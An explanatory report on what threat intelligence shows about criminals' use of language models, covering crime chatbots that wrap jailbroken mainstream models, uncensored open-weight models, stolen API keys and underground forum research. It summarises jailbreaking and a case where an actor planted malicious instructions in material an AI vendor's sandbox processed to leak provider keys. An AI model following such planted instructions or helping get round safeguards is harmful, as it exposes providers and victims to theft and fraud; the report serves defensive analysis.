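# What threat intelligence shows about criminal use of language models for cybercrime

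## Background: how cybercrime works and how investigators observe it

Cybercrime includes offences against computers, such as breaking into a company's network, and older offences, such as fraud, that people now commit using computers. Threat intelligence is the organised collection and analysis of evidence about attackers, their tools and their methods. Security firms sell it, police and government agencies produce it, and academics do similar work when they study the forums where criminals talk. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, all of these groups have looked for signs that criminals use large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which write text and computer code in response to instructions in ordinary language. The companies that develop the models also look for these signs in records of their customers' requests.

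How much a language model adds to a crime depends on what the criminal could already do or buy, and cybercriminals can buy much of what they need.

### A trade with suppliers

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of underground forums, traces the development of cybercrime-as-a-service, in which criminals sell or rent tools, access and labour to other criminals. In the 1980s, a small number of fairly skilled enthusiasts built their own tools and broke into networks, largely as an experiment. The web then brought in many younger apprentices, known on the forums as "skids", who used other people's tools with little idea of how they worked. The tools were awkward to use, so a second market grew up in helping buyers set them up. Toolmakers eventually found that it was more profitable to sell the tool and labour together as a finished service.

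Ransomware is a good example of the division of labour. It is malicious software (malware) that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for unlocking them. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023), a white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency, describes the supply chain and gives some prices. A "stealer", a program that harvests passwords and other data from infected computers, costs hundreds to thousands of dollars a month. Marketplaces sell the stolen logins in bulk, typically for under $100 for most services. Initial access brokers buy them in quantity, test which ones give access to a real business's network, estimate what the business is worth and resell the best for thousands of dollars. Other suppliers alter malware so that antivirus programs miss it, or turn the ransom into spendable money.

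The ransomware usually comes from a group that rents it out to "affiliates", along with a portal for negotiating and a website for publishing stolen files. The affiliate breaks in and keeps most of the ransom. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), an assessment by the EU's police agency, puts the affiliate's share at 80 to 85% with Qilin, a dominant ransomware family of 2025. Almost anyone can join a public affiliate programme, but other groups are closed. These closed groups write their own malware and buy much less from outsiders, and their members have probably worked together for years.

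Cybercrime services can make money without selling good products. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026), on the trade in disguising malware, cites an analysis of one service that disguised Android malware. Its disguises were mediocre, but it still earned an estimated $5,100 to $61,160 in six months.

Measures of skill among the customers are crude, but they suggest that skilled users are a minority. *Identifying Key Expert Actors in Cybercrime Forums Based on their Technical Expertise* (Ruellan, Labrèche and Paquet-Clouston, 2025) collected forum posts that mentioned a publicly catalogued software flaw and linked each flaw to the kinds of attack it permits. It graded 2,321 posters on 116 forums by the skill those attacks require and by the posters' commitment to their speciality. About 4% scored high on both measures, and about half scored low on both. Mentioning a difficult attack doesn't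 show that someone can carry it out, and more than half of these people had posted on the subject only once. The sample also leaves out everyone who never discussed a specific flaw, so the skilled share of a whole forum is probably smaller. *Identifying Proficient Cybercriminals Through Text and Network Analysis* (2020) sorted hacker-forum users by the topics they wrote about and set aside around 79% of them as having little or no technical skill.

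Most people on these forums are low-skill actors who cannot write or adapt attack tools unaided and rely on what others have made. Even the skilled minority seldom invents much. According to Hughes et al., universities, security companies and state agencies find new classes of software flaw, while the underground, which has no research budget, rarely if ever does. Duller work, such as administration, handling customers and getting the money out, holds many criminal businesses back.

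Only part of the trade is visible on underground forums. *Entanglement* (2022), a study of an internet marketing forum, cites two earlier surveys that found few "as-a-service" advertisements on underground forums, despite clear evidence of specialisation. This may be because much of the work requires IT skill but no secrecy. A criminal who needs a website can hire an ordinary web developer, who may never learn what it is for.

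### One theft, step by step

Investigators call the sequence of stages in an attack, from first research to final damage, the kill chain. Suppose a thief wants the customer records of a travel agency:

1. Reconnaissance: the thief finds out which of the agency's systems face the internet and who works there.
2. Initial access: the thief logs in as an employee, with a password that came from a stealer or from a phishing email (a message that tricks the reader into giving it away).
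3. Foothold: the thief sets up a way to return if the employee changes the password, and looks for an account with more rights.
4. Lateral movement: from the employee's machine the thief moves to others on the same network, until one of them turns out to hold the customer database.
5. Exfiltration: the thief copies the records out, ideally without setting off an alarm.
6. Extortion: the thief threatens to publish the records unless the agency pays. Some groups now work this way throughout and never encrypt anything.

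Real cases are less orderly. The NCSC and National Crime Agency say that criminals gain most of their access opportunistically, by scanning for weak systems or buying logins in bulk, and then pick out the promising victims. Our thief would more likely have chosen the travel agency because its password happened to be for sale.

Analysts compare break-ins using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It distinguishes tactics, which are the attacker's aims at a given point (such as lateral movement), from techniques, which are particular ways of achieving them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which reports work done at the AI developer Anthropic, uses a version with 14 tactics and several hundred techniques. An ATT&CK profile lists what an attacker did, but it doesn't record whether a person or software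 decided what to do next, a distinction that used not to matter.

This matters now because of agents. A chatbot can draft the phishing email in the second step or write a script for the fifth, but a person has to send the email and run the script. An agent is a language model that runs commands and uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. Hughes et al. describe how this works. Developers train the model to produce, besides ordinary text, instructions in a fixed format, such as a request to read a certain file. A surrounding program detects the instruction, carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next instruction. Scaffolding is the code, tools and stored instructions around the model that keep this loop running. Depending on its scaffolding, the same model may only supply information or may come closer to carrying out the operation itself. In the travel agency's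 case, a thief with a working login could in principle tell an agent to find the customer database and leave the third and fourth steps to the agent.

### What counts as uplift

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than with the tools available without it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes it as the harm an actor caused with AI compared with the harm they would have caused without it, and assesses it by speed, scale and depth. In the travel agency case, speed is the time from the first login to the stolen database. Scale is how many other agencies the thief robs in the same month. Depth is how far the thief gets into each network and how much of what is there they can understand and use.

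Every claim of uplift includes a guess about what the criminal would have done without the model, because nobody observes the same criminal both with and without one. If a novice gets a chatbot to write a password stealer when a better one was already for rent with customer support, the uplift is close to zero, or perhaps equal to the rental fee saved, even though the result looks alarming. For an experienced programmer, the model's help should be compared with what search engines, old code and colleagues already provide.

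Four different effects go by the one name, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

- New people become able to attack. Someone with no skills, and no money or contacts to make up for it, carries out a theft that was out of reach before. The sign to look for is offenders with no history and no other source of tools.
- The same people work faster. A competent thief finishes in an afternoon what used to take a week. The number of victims need not change at all, if finding buyers or laundering money is what takes the time.
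- Each person reaches more victims. One thief runs twenty break-ins side by side, or a fraudster keeps up conversations in languages he doesn't speak. Harm grows while the number of criminals stays put.
- Attacks become possible that nobody could mount before, whatever their skill or budget. This is the hardest to establish, since it takes more than showing that a particular attacker had not done it before.

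Much of the concern in early forecasts was about newcomers to cybercrime. The NCSC's *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI* (2024) predicted that AI would help relatively unskilled attackers gain access and gather information, which would add to the ransomware threat within two years.

### Four windows on criminals

Nearly everything outsiders know about criminals' use of language models comes from forums, model developers' records, files that attackers lose control of, or investigations of break-ins. Each source misses different activity, and the people who publish from it have their own reasons for doing so.

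Forums show what criminals say to one another. Europol describes them as the entry point for beginners, with tutorials and recruitment, so they are a good place to watch newcomers. They reveal less about established groups, which talk in private, and Europol reports that users are moving from the big old forums to smaller, invitation-only ones. Posts are also unreliable evidence of what criminals do, because sellers advertise products that may not work, members boast, and people who have found a profitable method have good reason to keep quiet about it. The firms that collect this material often sell monitoring of the same forums, so they benefit commercially from alarming threads. Hughes and colleagues write that security providers have clear incentives to present small-scale experiments as a major phenomenon. Academics also have an incentive to publish striking results, including ones that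 debunk earlier claims, but the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre licenses its forum collection to other researchers, who can check findings against the data.

A great advantage of developers' telemetry, the records a company holds of activity on its own service, is that it shows both a criminal's request for help with a particular step and the model's answer. It does not cover people who use a competitor's model or run an open-weight model, which anybody can download and operate without its developer's supervision. Developers also miss criminals whose requests look innocent, and they often cannot tell whether an attack worked.

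Published cases are also a selected sample. Anthropic writes that the cases it describes are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. Guru and colleagues analysed only the banned accounts they had enough detail on to map the activity onto ATT&CK, and they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to a trend in their data. Developers also have mixed incentives to publish. Publishing such cases shows customers and governments that a developer is vigilant and, intentionally or not, advertises a product capable enough to be dangerous, but it also requires the embarrassing admission that criminals used the product. A more practical problem is that developers generally don't share the underlying data.

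Files recovered from attackers give investigators the most direct view of how attackers work. Many AI tools that run on the user's own machine store a prompt log, a record of instructions and replies, and an attacker who leaves a server open to the internet may expose all of it. Other files come from police seizures and from leaks by rivals or insiders. In 2025, leaks exposed the negotiation messages of the ransomware group LockBit and the internal chats of another, BlackBasta. Such files include failures and dead ends that nobody would post on a forum. However, they over-represent careless attackers, and Europol notes that closed ransomware groups are less likely to leave traces in seized or leaked data because they buy fewer services from others. One server may also hold only one person's work over a few weeks, and a model's report in the log that it succeeded doesn't prove that it did.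 Those who publicize the files also benefit from doing so. A security researcher who finds an open server gets an exclusive story, while a police force gets a success to announce and sometimes an argument for more powers. Europol's assessment, for example, calls for longer data retention and better lawful access alongside its description of the threat.

Incident response means finding out what happened after a break-in and how to repair the damage. Responders see real victims and real damage, which forums and chat records can't show. But they see only victims who noticed the break-in and either could pay for help or had a duty to report it. Responders usually can't see whether the attacker used AI, because a script does the same thing on a victim's machine whether a person or a model wrote it. They have to infer AI use from unusual speed or oddly tidy code. Public tallies also have gaps.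 Websites where ransomware groups name their victims leave out those who paid. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws with AI, cautions that Verizon and Mandiant, two companies with widely quoted breach statistics, sample different kinds of events.

The commercial motive behind threat intelligence reports is the best documented. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) collected 629 public reports by threat intelligence firms from 2009 to 2018 and argued that such reports serve mainly to market the firms' paid services. It drew on an interview with a researcher at one firm, public statements and earlier studies to identify three criteria firms use to choose which operations to report: a unique method, a prominent victim and a prominent attacker. Threats to civil society groups, which can seldom pay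 for protection, appeared in 82 of the reports (13%) and were the main subject of 22. The study covered targeted attacks, many of them by states, and its data end four years before the release of ChatGPT. Still, criminal use of a language model fits the first criterion rather well, since a break-in with AI is more newsworthy than the same break-in with a rented stealer.

Even firms in the same line of business see different things. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites a comparison of two leading vendors' paid feeds by researchers with full access to both. The feeds overlapped by only 2.5 to 4.0% on the attackers they tracked. Either the vendors are watching different parts of attackers' activity, or there is much more of it than the two have detected between them.

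## How criminals obtain language models

Criminals can get a language model by subscribing to a chatbot sold for crime, downloading a model and running it privately, opening an account with a mainstream provider, or stealing someone else's access. Chatbots sold for crime attracted most of the attention in 2023, but many of them are mainstream models under a new name. This matters because the supply route determines who can see criminals' requests and who can cut off their access.

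### Chatbots sold for crime

In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho of the security company Trend Micro date the launch of WormGPT, the brand that made the idea of a criminal chatbot famous, to March 2023. Rapid7, another security company, reports in its market survey *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) that WormGPT's creator closed it that August after a burst of press and police attention. FraudGPT went on sale in mid-2023 for a few hundred dollars a month. Rapid7 found that most FraudGPT buyers have little interest in complex malware and use the tool for routine fraud work, such as creating lookalike login pages, deceptive emails and scam scripts.

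*Malla* (Lin et al., 2024) was the first systematic study of the trade. Using data from 2023, it examined 212 malicious applications and identified eight models behind them. The sellers either misused a commercial model through its public interface or sold access to an uncensored model that anyone could download. Those eight models are now outdated, but sellers still use both methods.

The WormGPT name is also still in use, though probably nothing else of the original survives. Ciancaglini and Sancho found several Telegram channels and chatbots exploiting the name. They also found a website whose operators claim to have raised over $3 million from 147 investors for a new model, a figure the two researchers doubt. Rapid7 regards many lesser brands, such as WolfGPT and Evil-GPT, as scam-of-the-month services on Telegram, though it says some do give uncensored answers.

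Prices vary widely. KawaiiGPT, which security companies began to report on in late 2025, is free. Membership of the minor Telegram services starts at a few dozen dollars. Xanthorox, a newer and more ambitiously marketed product, costs $300 a month, and Rapid7 says that professional-grade systems can cost thousands. A criminal who already rents information-stealing malware would probably not find most of these prices high. Rapid7 warns that prices keep changing because of takedowns, fraud and rebranding. An asking price is also not evidence that anyone pays it.

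### Behind the brand names

At the end of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho could find no home-grown model running on criminals' own infrastructure. The typical product was a wrapper, a program that passes the customer's request to somebody else's model and returns the answer. The operator adds a jailbreak, a way of getting the model to answer requests it should refuse. Using an existing model makes economic sense because training a competitive one takes enormous amounts of computing power, data and expertise, and legitimate companies have already spent billions doing so.

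The operator of Xanthorox, the best-examined case, advertises an uncensored model on private servers. Ciancaglini and Sancho analysed the chatbot and concluded that it sends requests, by a disguised route, to one or more mainstream models from companies such as Google. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, reported that Xanthorox used open-source software to connect several commercial and third-party AI products, including Google's Gemini. Because outside analysts and a supplier reached the same result from different evidence, this is one of the better-supported findings about the criminal underground.

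Google disabled all the accounts and projects it had linked to Xanthorox. In June, Rapid7 still listed the product among the main brands and reproduced its price list. The brand evidently survived the ban, though the listing doesn't show that the product worked as well as before, or at all.

Other criminal products also rely on existing models. Rapid7 says that recent versions of WormGPT are often basic wrappers around models such as Grok and Mixtral, and that FraudGPT has also moved to jailbroken commercial models. KawaiiGPT relies on DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2, according to Ciancaglini and Sancho. ThreatDown's *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026), a security vendor's announcement of its annual report, describes malicious tools with pricing pages and checkouts that anyone can find through Google. The company's researchers traced the tools' infrastructure and found models rented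 from well-known providers. Security companies' interest in alarming findings is less of a worry here, because reports of criminals building their own AI would serve their marketing better than reports of criminals reselling existing models.

A buyer of such a wrapper pays mainly for convenience. Somebody else keeps the jailbreak working, and the account with the provider isn't in the buyer's name. But the buyer has to trust a criminal stranger with every request. A wrapper adds little for anyone who could have got the same answers by using the model directly.

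### Models with the refusals removed

Anyone can alter an open-weight model after downloading it, and hobbyists publish many versions that no longer refuse requests. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, looked for these "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Testing hundreds of thousands of models was impractical, so they mapped how 17,104 of them were derived from one another and from known training data, and inferred that 11,598 lacked safeguards. All 84 in a random sample of these proved to be uncensored.

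The total is less alarming than it sounds, partly because about three quarters of the models are compressed copies of others. The list also includes plain base models that never had refusals to remove, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, with more than 19 million downloads. Most of the demand seems to have little to do with hacking. The descriptions of 3,446 models mention adult role-play, while 413 mention offensive cybersecurity. Of 52 websites that the researchers confirmed were running on uncensored models, 37 offered adult role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code.

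To find out what cybercriminals do with these models, Lin and colleagues searched three forums (Hack Forums, XSS and BreachForums) for 1,124 keywords from the models' names. The search returned 16,106 listings. They filtered these for terms related to language models, checked the remaining listings by hand, and kept 32, which together named 61 uncensored models. The 16,106 listings are search hits, many of them presumably on words with other meanings, so 32 out of 16,106 is not the share of forum posts that mention these models. The search would miss any seller who conceals which model a product uses.

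Twenty of the 32 listings advertised finished applications. One was for WormGPT, whose seller claimed to run it on GPT-J-6B, a small open-weight model from 2021. In the other twelve, experienced users gave free instructions for setting up a private equivalent and recommended models for it.

In a later count, in July 2026, ThreatDown found more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored" or "unfiltered", and more than 22 million downloads of them in 30 days. This is about half as many models as the earlier study found, but ThreatDown counted only those whose publishers had labelled them this way, so the difference isn't evidence that the supply has shrunk. The number of downloads isn't the number of users either, since one person or automated system can download a model repeatedly. The figures do show that uncensored models are free and easy to find.

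A major attraction of open-weight models for criminals is that they can run them privately, so the developer never sees their requests. This requires suitable hardware, but criminals can use computers they have broken into. Techzine's *Google*, a news report on Google's findings of September 2026, describes a China-linked espionage group that runs open-weight models on such computers to avoid the monitoring on commercial services.

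### Ordinary accounts and discounted ones

The simplest way for criminals to obtain a language model is to sign up for a legitimate service. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in February 2026 that such services remained popular with attackers. Its May report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), found that attackers, like other users, most often used AI for research and troubleshooting. Ordinary subscriptions come with safeguards, meaning the refusals, classifiers, monitoring and bans that developers use against misuse. But a request to translate a letter or repair a faulty script looks much the same whether or not a criminal sends it.

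The main risk of using a commercial model is losing the account, so it helps to have several. The May tracker describes automated tools that register paid accounts in bulk, and relay software that pools several accounts behind one connection. The users Google names are espionage groups linked to China, but much of the software is public, and Google says cybercriminals also use commercial models.

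Other people supply the accounts for a fee. The security company eSentire found a seller renting shared access to ChatGPT Plus accounts at $6.99 for a month or $34.99 for a year, much less than even the cheap crime chatbots cost. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes resellers who advertise discounts of 70 to 90% on mainstream models. Some register large numbers of fake customers to collect the free credits that cloud companies give to new users and start-ups, then use those credits to run their own customers' requests. One such service, Poison Claude, accidentally exposed figures showing nearly 900 active users. Kirk's employer, the login-security company Okta, recorded over 105,000 attempts in a month to sign up for free trials at a single AI video company, all from 251 internet addresses.

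Many of the buyers may never have attacked anyone. Some want a lower price, and Kirk thinks it highly probable that others are in China, where people can't directly use the leading American models. The size of this market is therefore a poor measure of AI-assisted cybercrime. But criminals who buy access can blend in with customers who hide their location for other reasons.

### Why thieves want API keys

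Software normally connects to a commercial model with an API key, a secret code that lets a program use the service and bills the key's owner. The key usually works without a password or confirmation on a phone, so a thief who copies it can often use it immediately.

According to Anthropic, a stolen key gives a thief three benefits at once. The thief can sell it, because there are established markets for keys. The thief can also use computing at the owner's expense. Kirk reports that one software architect was billed $25,000 for use he had never authorised, and that another organisation's bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone contained the fraud. The key also hides the thief, because the provider's records attribute the activity to the rightful owner. Some of the intruders in Anthropic's report switched to using a victim's keys for their attacks as soon as they had stolen them.

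Developers leave API keys in public code, mobile apps and websites, and stealers collect them from infected computers along with session tokens, the pieces of data that keep a browser logged in. Okta examined a batch of stealer data that criminals released for free on Telegram in August 2026, covering 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. It found 561 Anthropic session tokens on 404 of the machines, about 7%, but only 164 of the tokens had not yet expired. Okta writes that most of the machines held AI-related tokens, but this depends on counting Google logins, which also cover email and Google's other services. The whole batch contained only 24 valid API keys, for four AI services.

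Even at that rate, there is enough stealer data to make the search worthwhile, and thieves can sort it with software. CyberInsider reports that Google found an exposed server with a system for organising and testing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, some of them for AI services. Thieves can also set up AI access that the victim never had. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an intruder who got into a company's cloud account, switched on its AI services and then applied for a larger GPU quota.

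According to Anthropic, thieves often sell keys through brokers to fraudulent resellers, who use each key until it is exhausted and then replace it. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021, whose members speak Russian and Ukrainian, offered cheap access to Claude, Anthropic's model, but sent customers' requests to a different model. The software that customers installed also stole their Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers.

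GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking, financially motivated actor, targeted AI companies directly. It had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology platforms, and in one case sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for about 26 gigabytes of stolen data. It then attacked an AI vendor that ran automated evaluations in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated. The actor planted malicious instructions in material that the system processed, and the sandbox exposed its credentials, including the vendor's working keys for several AI providers. The actor then switched to those keys to continue its attacks on the same vendor and on unrelated targets.

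A follow-up campaign from the same infrastructure targeted roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, though not all of them were necessarily breached. The actor had found one method that worked and repeated it with small changes. The actor's stated aim was to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says that more than a dozen different attempts to do so all failed, that the stolen keys came from customers, and that its own systems remained secure. Anthropic is the only source for these claims and has an interest in their being believed.

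Google's researchers reported in September 2026 that average underground prices for accounts with Gemini, Claude and the coding tools Cursor Pro and Devin had more than doubled that year, according to Mitchell. Google attributes this to the cost of premium models and large-scale computing. Bans could also have raised prices by shrinking the supply, and a shift towards more expensive kinds of account could have raised the average. Buyers are paying more for stolen access to leading models even though uncensored models are free, presumably because they think the difference in quality is worth the price.

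### What one developer can shut off

The evidence so far suggests that mainstream models are the most important source for criminals. They use these models through their own accounts, stolen accounts, and crime chatbots, whose users often don't know whose model they are using. But much of this evidence comes from developers' telemetry, which doesn't cover downloaded models, so private use of those models could be much more common than the published cases suggest.

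Because so many products depend on so few suppliers, a developer can disrupt all of a wrapper's customers at once by banning the wrapper's accounts. But the operator can then switch to a competitor's model, and the customers may not notice. GTG-50021's customers, for example, believed they were using Claude when they weren't. The developer may lose track of a criminal without stopping the crime unless it shares what it knows with the other suppliers.

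Identity checks at sign-up don't stop criminals who use stolen keys, because the rightful owner has already passed them. Suspending the account stops the thief but also cuts off a paying customer, and the name on the account leads investigators to the victim. Refusals and classifiers are more effective because they depend on what each request contains, and every request still has to reach the model. Some of the most useful defences are in customers' control. They can cap spending on a key or restrict it to known internet addresses, which makes a stolen copy worth much less.

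None of this applies to an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it. At the end of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho judged that no uncensored model available for download was as powerful as the version of Gemini behind Xanthorox. As long as such a gap exists, a developer that blocks a criminal leaves them with a weaker tool, and the value of this safeguard is roughly proportional to the size of the gap.

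## What criminals say to each other on underground forums

Many criminals, especially beginners, use underground forums to discuss what works. The fullest account of what they say there about AI is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, which Hughes and colleagues published in March 2026 and revised in August. The paper reports a great deal of interest in AI and some adoption, mostly in spam and romance fraud, but very little evidence that AI had turned beginners into hackers.

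### How the researchers read the forums

The study draws on CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels, spanning more than 15 years. Some forums cover hacking in general, while others specialise in subjects such as stolen accounts, cheating at video games or romance scams. Other academics use the archive heavily, and Pankow, Hutchings and Clayton (2025) counted 131 papers based on the Centre's data.

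Hughes and colleagues searched for terms such as "GPT", "Claude", "AI" and "vibe coding" (having a model write a program from a plain-language description while paying little attention to the code). The search found 808,526 threads up to 10 December 2025, and they kept the 97,895 that began in November 2022 or later. Many of these aren't about AI, because the search terms included ordinary words such as "model" and "prompt", and a single match was enough to include a whole thread.

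Software then grouped the threads into 122 topics by similarity, and the researchers judged 11 of these to be about AI. No AI topic had more than 100 threads in any month. These counts are probably too low, because the researchers found that the software had left 43.7% of the threads on six boards devoted to AI without a topic.

The findings are mostly experienced readers' judgements of what is common and what is rare, with few percentages. Two researchers labelled recurring ideas in 3,203 threads, then grouped the labels into broader themes. They drew 300 threads at random across forums and dates, and another 300 across the topics. A language model running on their own computers picked the other 2,603 as relevant to vibe coding. About 80% of its picks were relevant, but when it sorted them into narrower categories, such as posts by people whom AI had helped overcome a barrier, it got nearly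 all the labels wrong. It also picked many long conversations about coding and missed more common uses that appeared in the random samples. One researcher read over 20,000 further discussions to get a better sense of the whole.

### Two futures and six stages

Hughes and colleagues compare what they read with two imagined extremes. They call the high extreme the Stand-Alone Complex, after a Japanese animated series. In this future, AI agents do most of the work of a criminal business, and an individual can buy a "crime gang in a box" and live off the income. People would still have to maintain the gang, since the tools would be unreliable and the police would interfere. The gangs would also fight harder over limited resources, such as infected computers.

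In the low scenario, Vibercrime, criminals get cheap help with coding, but the cybercrime business changes little. Skilled programmers work somewhat faster but spend part of the time they save checking the model's output. Beginners flood the market with fragile programs they don't understand.

The researchers also use a six-stage model, from earlier work by Ross Anderson and others, of how a criminal use of technology spreads. Spam blogs, which people fill with text to earn advertising money, are a convenient example:

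1. Preconditions: search engines send visitors to web pages, and advertisers pay for those visitors.
2. Barriers to entry: somebody has to write the pages, which a language model makes much cheaper.
3. Pathways to scale: one person can now run hundreds of pages.
4. Bottlenecks: machine-written pages tend to rank badly until a person edits them.
5. Defenders: the scheme grows only while search engines fail to filter it out.
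6. Saturation: too many blogs end up competing for the same visitors.

A model that writes well helps mainly with the second and third stages, and a scheme can still fail at any of the later ones. Hughes and colleagues therefore put little weight on laboratory demonstrations of what a jailbroken model can produce. A demonstration may show that a barrier is gone, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone can make a living from the crime.

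### Why beginners gained little

Most posts about criminal chatbots asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking. Reviews were largely negative, and the researchers found no significant evidence of beginners successfully using these products to learn or to build a working tool. In 2024, the self-described developers of one much-publicised product called it "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Even WormGPT never appeared in more than 25 threads at any time.

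Ordinary chatbots were more useful, mainly to people who could already program. One user spent an hour trying ten scripts for downloading and listing emails, but none did quite what he wanted. ChatGPT then wrote one that worked the first time. Another user warned that people without some knowledge of programming can't tell which part of the code has broken, and will struggle even to ask the model to fix it. Most of the success stories were about day jobs or innocent hobby projects.

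Up to the end of 2025, Hughes and colleagues saw no credible account of a model finding a new software flaw or making malware meaningfully better. Forum users sometimes ridiculed such attempts. When one user posted a tutorial on disguising malware with code from the Chinese model DeepSeek, another replied that if this was the next generation of malware, a threat analyst could finish the day's work in an hour.

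The main reason for the lack of uplift is that beginners could already buy a ready-made script, or wait until its seller gave it away because it had lost most of its value. For someone who can't repair code, a script that others have tested is usually a better choice than a new program from a chatbot.

Skilled users' gains are harder to estimate. Hughes and colleagues point out that people judge their own productivity badly, citing an experiment from early 2025 in which software developers expected AI to speed them up but took 19% longer with it. The tools used in that experiment are now long out of date.

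### Where AI caught on

Adoption was much clearer in schemes that earn very little per page, message or account. From 2024, people who ran spam blogs complained that their income was falling. They blamed chatbots and Google's AI summaries, which answer questions without sending anyone to a website. Many responded by using language models to produce more pages. One suggested creating hundreds of pages by copying a public directory, such as one of local doctors, and having a model turn each entry into sentences. Others sold machine-written e-books. These schemes often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week and still involved a lot of copying, pasting and editing.

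Social media bots are a similar case. Platforms catch bots partly by spotting repeated patterns, and a language model can word every message differently. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, a public summary of the research, lists hiding these patterns among the most successful uses, along with running bots for fraud and misogynistic harassment. Some forum members were also trying to get mainstream chatbots to recommend their products. They already had experience building fake reputations on Reddit, a discussion site that chatbots draw on for answers.

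Some romance scammers tried to use AI to hold more conversations at once, although others warned that a complicated question soon revealed the AI. The rest used it to put more effort into fewer victims. One seller of sexual content described posing as a woman with an invented face and a cloned voice, and in rare cases appearing as her on live video calls. Forum members thought AI also hurt this business, because some potential victims now talked to romantic chatbots instead and others had grown more suspicious. A few advised charging extra for conversation with a real person.

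People in all these trades relied on automation and pre-made material long before ChatGPT. They can also tolerate a high failure rate, because a bad page or an unconvincing message does them almost no harm. Failure matters more in a break-in, where one clumsy step can alert the victim.

Corporate fraud with cloned voices or faked video hardly appears in the data, except when members discuss the news. Hughes and colleagues suspect that the groups behind it are more professional and don't discuss it on these forums.

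### What safeguards did to the conversation

Early on, forum members jailbroke mainstream chatbots fairly easily. After late 2024 they complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week, though many found DeepSeek more permissive than American models. Some turned to downloaded models, where a jailbreak never stops working because the model never changes, but they found these models slower and less capable.

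Hughes and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of the AI industry, call this compelling evidence that safeguards work. A jailbreak that lasts three days will satisfy someone's curiosity, but it is of little use to a business that has to run every day. They also suggest tracking what criminals charge for getting around safeguards. In 2023, one seller asked $1 for a fake nude picture of a real woman. Buyers have little reason to pay for something they can easily make themselves, so a rising price might show that safeguards were getting stronger.

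But most of the evidence is complaints, which don't show how many people gave up. Safeguards also do little to stop skilled members from using models to fix ordinary code, the use they found most helpful, because those requests contain nothing harmful.

### Learning from other people

Hughes and colleagues think beginners come to cybercrime forums for company, reputation and a sense of being a hacker, as well as for instructions. In their view, the common fear that an uncensored chatbot could act as a private tutor for would-be criminals rests on a misunderstanding of how people enter cybercrime. Even the long threads about criminal chatbots struck them as a shared pastime, much like buying hacking gadgets and never using them.

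Forum members complained about people who posted chatbot text to build a reputation, and one wrote that he came for human interaction and could find a chatbot elsewhere. Some forum owners added chatbots, hoping to revive interest, but met considerable scepticism. Members also learn AI skills from each other. Lin and colleagues found experienced users explaining uncensored models to newcomers, as forum veterans have always done with other skills.

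One weakness of this argument is that the people who post on forums are the ones who wanted a community. A beginner who learned everything from a chatbot would have no need to join, so the archive would contain no trace of them. Several forums report falling traffic, which members attribute to Google's AI summaries and an ageing membership, but traffic would also fall if some newcomers were taking their questions to a chatbot.

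### Vetted forums and a dark-web count

Anyone can join the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, so more serious criminals may talk elsewhere. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) partly fills this gap. The researchers worked with Flare Systems, a company that monitors criminal forums, including some that vet their members or admit them by invitation. Its search tool returned 12,707 threads from January to July 2025 about malicious uses of AI. The researchers reviewed summaries of these and kept 163 threads from 21 forums. About 45% came from two of the vetted forums, XSS and Exploit.in. The researchers rated almost a third of all the conversations as highly expert.

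In the forum discussions coded by Dupont and colleagues, the most frequent theme, at 24.4% of the material, was the misuse of mainstream AI products, and about half of that concerned jailbreaking. Members named 27 criminal products, but 21 of them came up only once or twice. Another 17.6% of the material expressed concerns, half of which were doubts about how useful AI was, including complaints about its bad code. Members also complained that AI-written posts were making the forums less informative, and some feared that AI companies were watching them. One member of the XSS forum advised others to imagine, whenever they opened a chat, that the police had called them in for questioning. Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of experimental curiosity. Members had more promising ideas for scams than for malware, such as software that feeds a call-centre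 fraudster persuasive arguments during the call.

Some of the sceptics had a personal stake. One experienced member argued at length that good malware still required human expertise, then admitted he was probably trying to protect his job. Another, on a French forum, called AI a huge time saver and was frightened by the thought of a beginner with the same tools. The people best able to judge AI's code are often the ones whose income it threatens, which is a reason to discount some of the scorn in the Cambridge data too. Undercover analysts also post on these forums, and nobody knows how many of the posts are theirs.

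Because Dupont and colleagues selected threads about AI, their figures don't measure how much of the forums' discussion is about AI. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) give a rough measure in *All the Pieces Matter!*. They searched for 32 AI-related terms in 373,024 posts and comments from nine fraud-related boards on Dread, a dark-web forum, dating from 2018 to January 2026. Only 1,102 (0.30%) matched, and 62% of those were on the hacking board. AI didn't come up on the bank fraud board until May 2024, or on the money-laundering board until February 2025. Those two boards had eight mentions between them.

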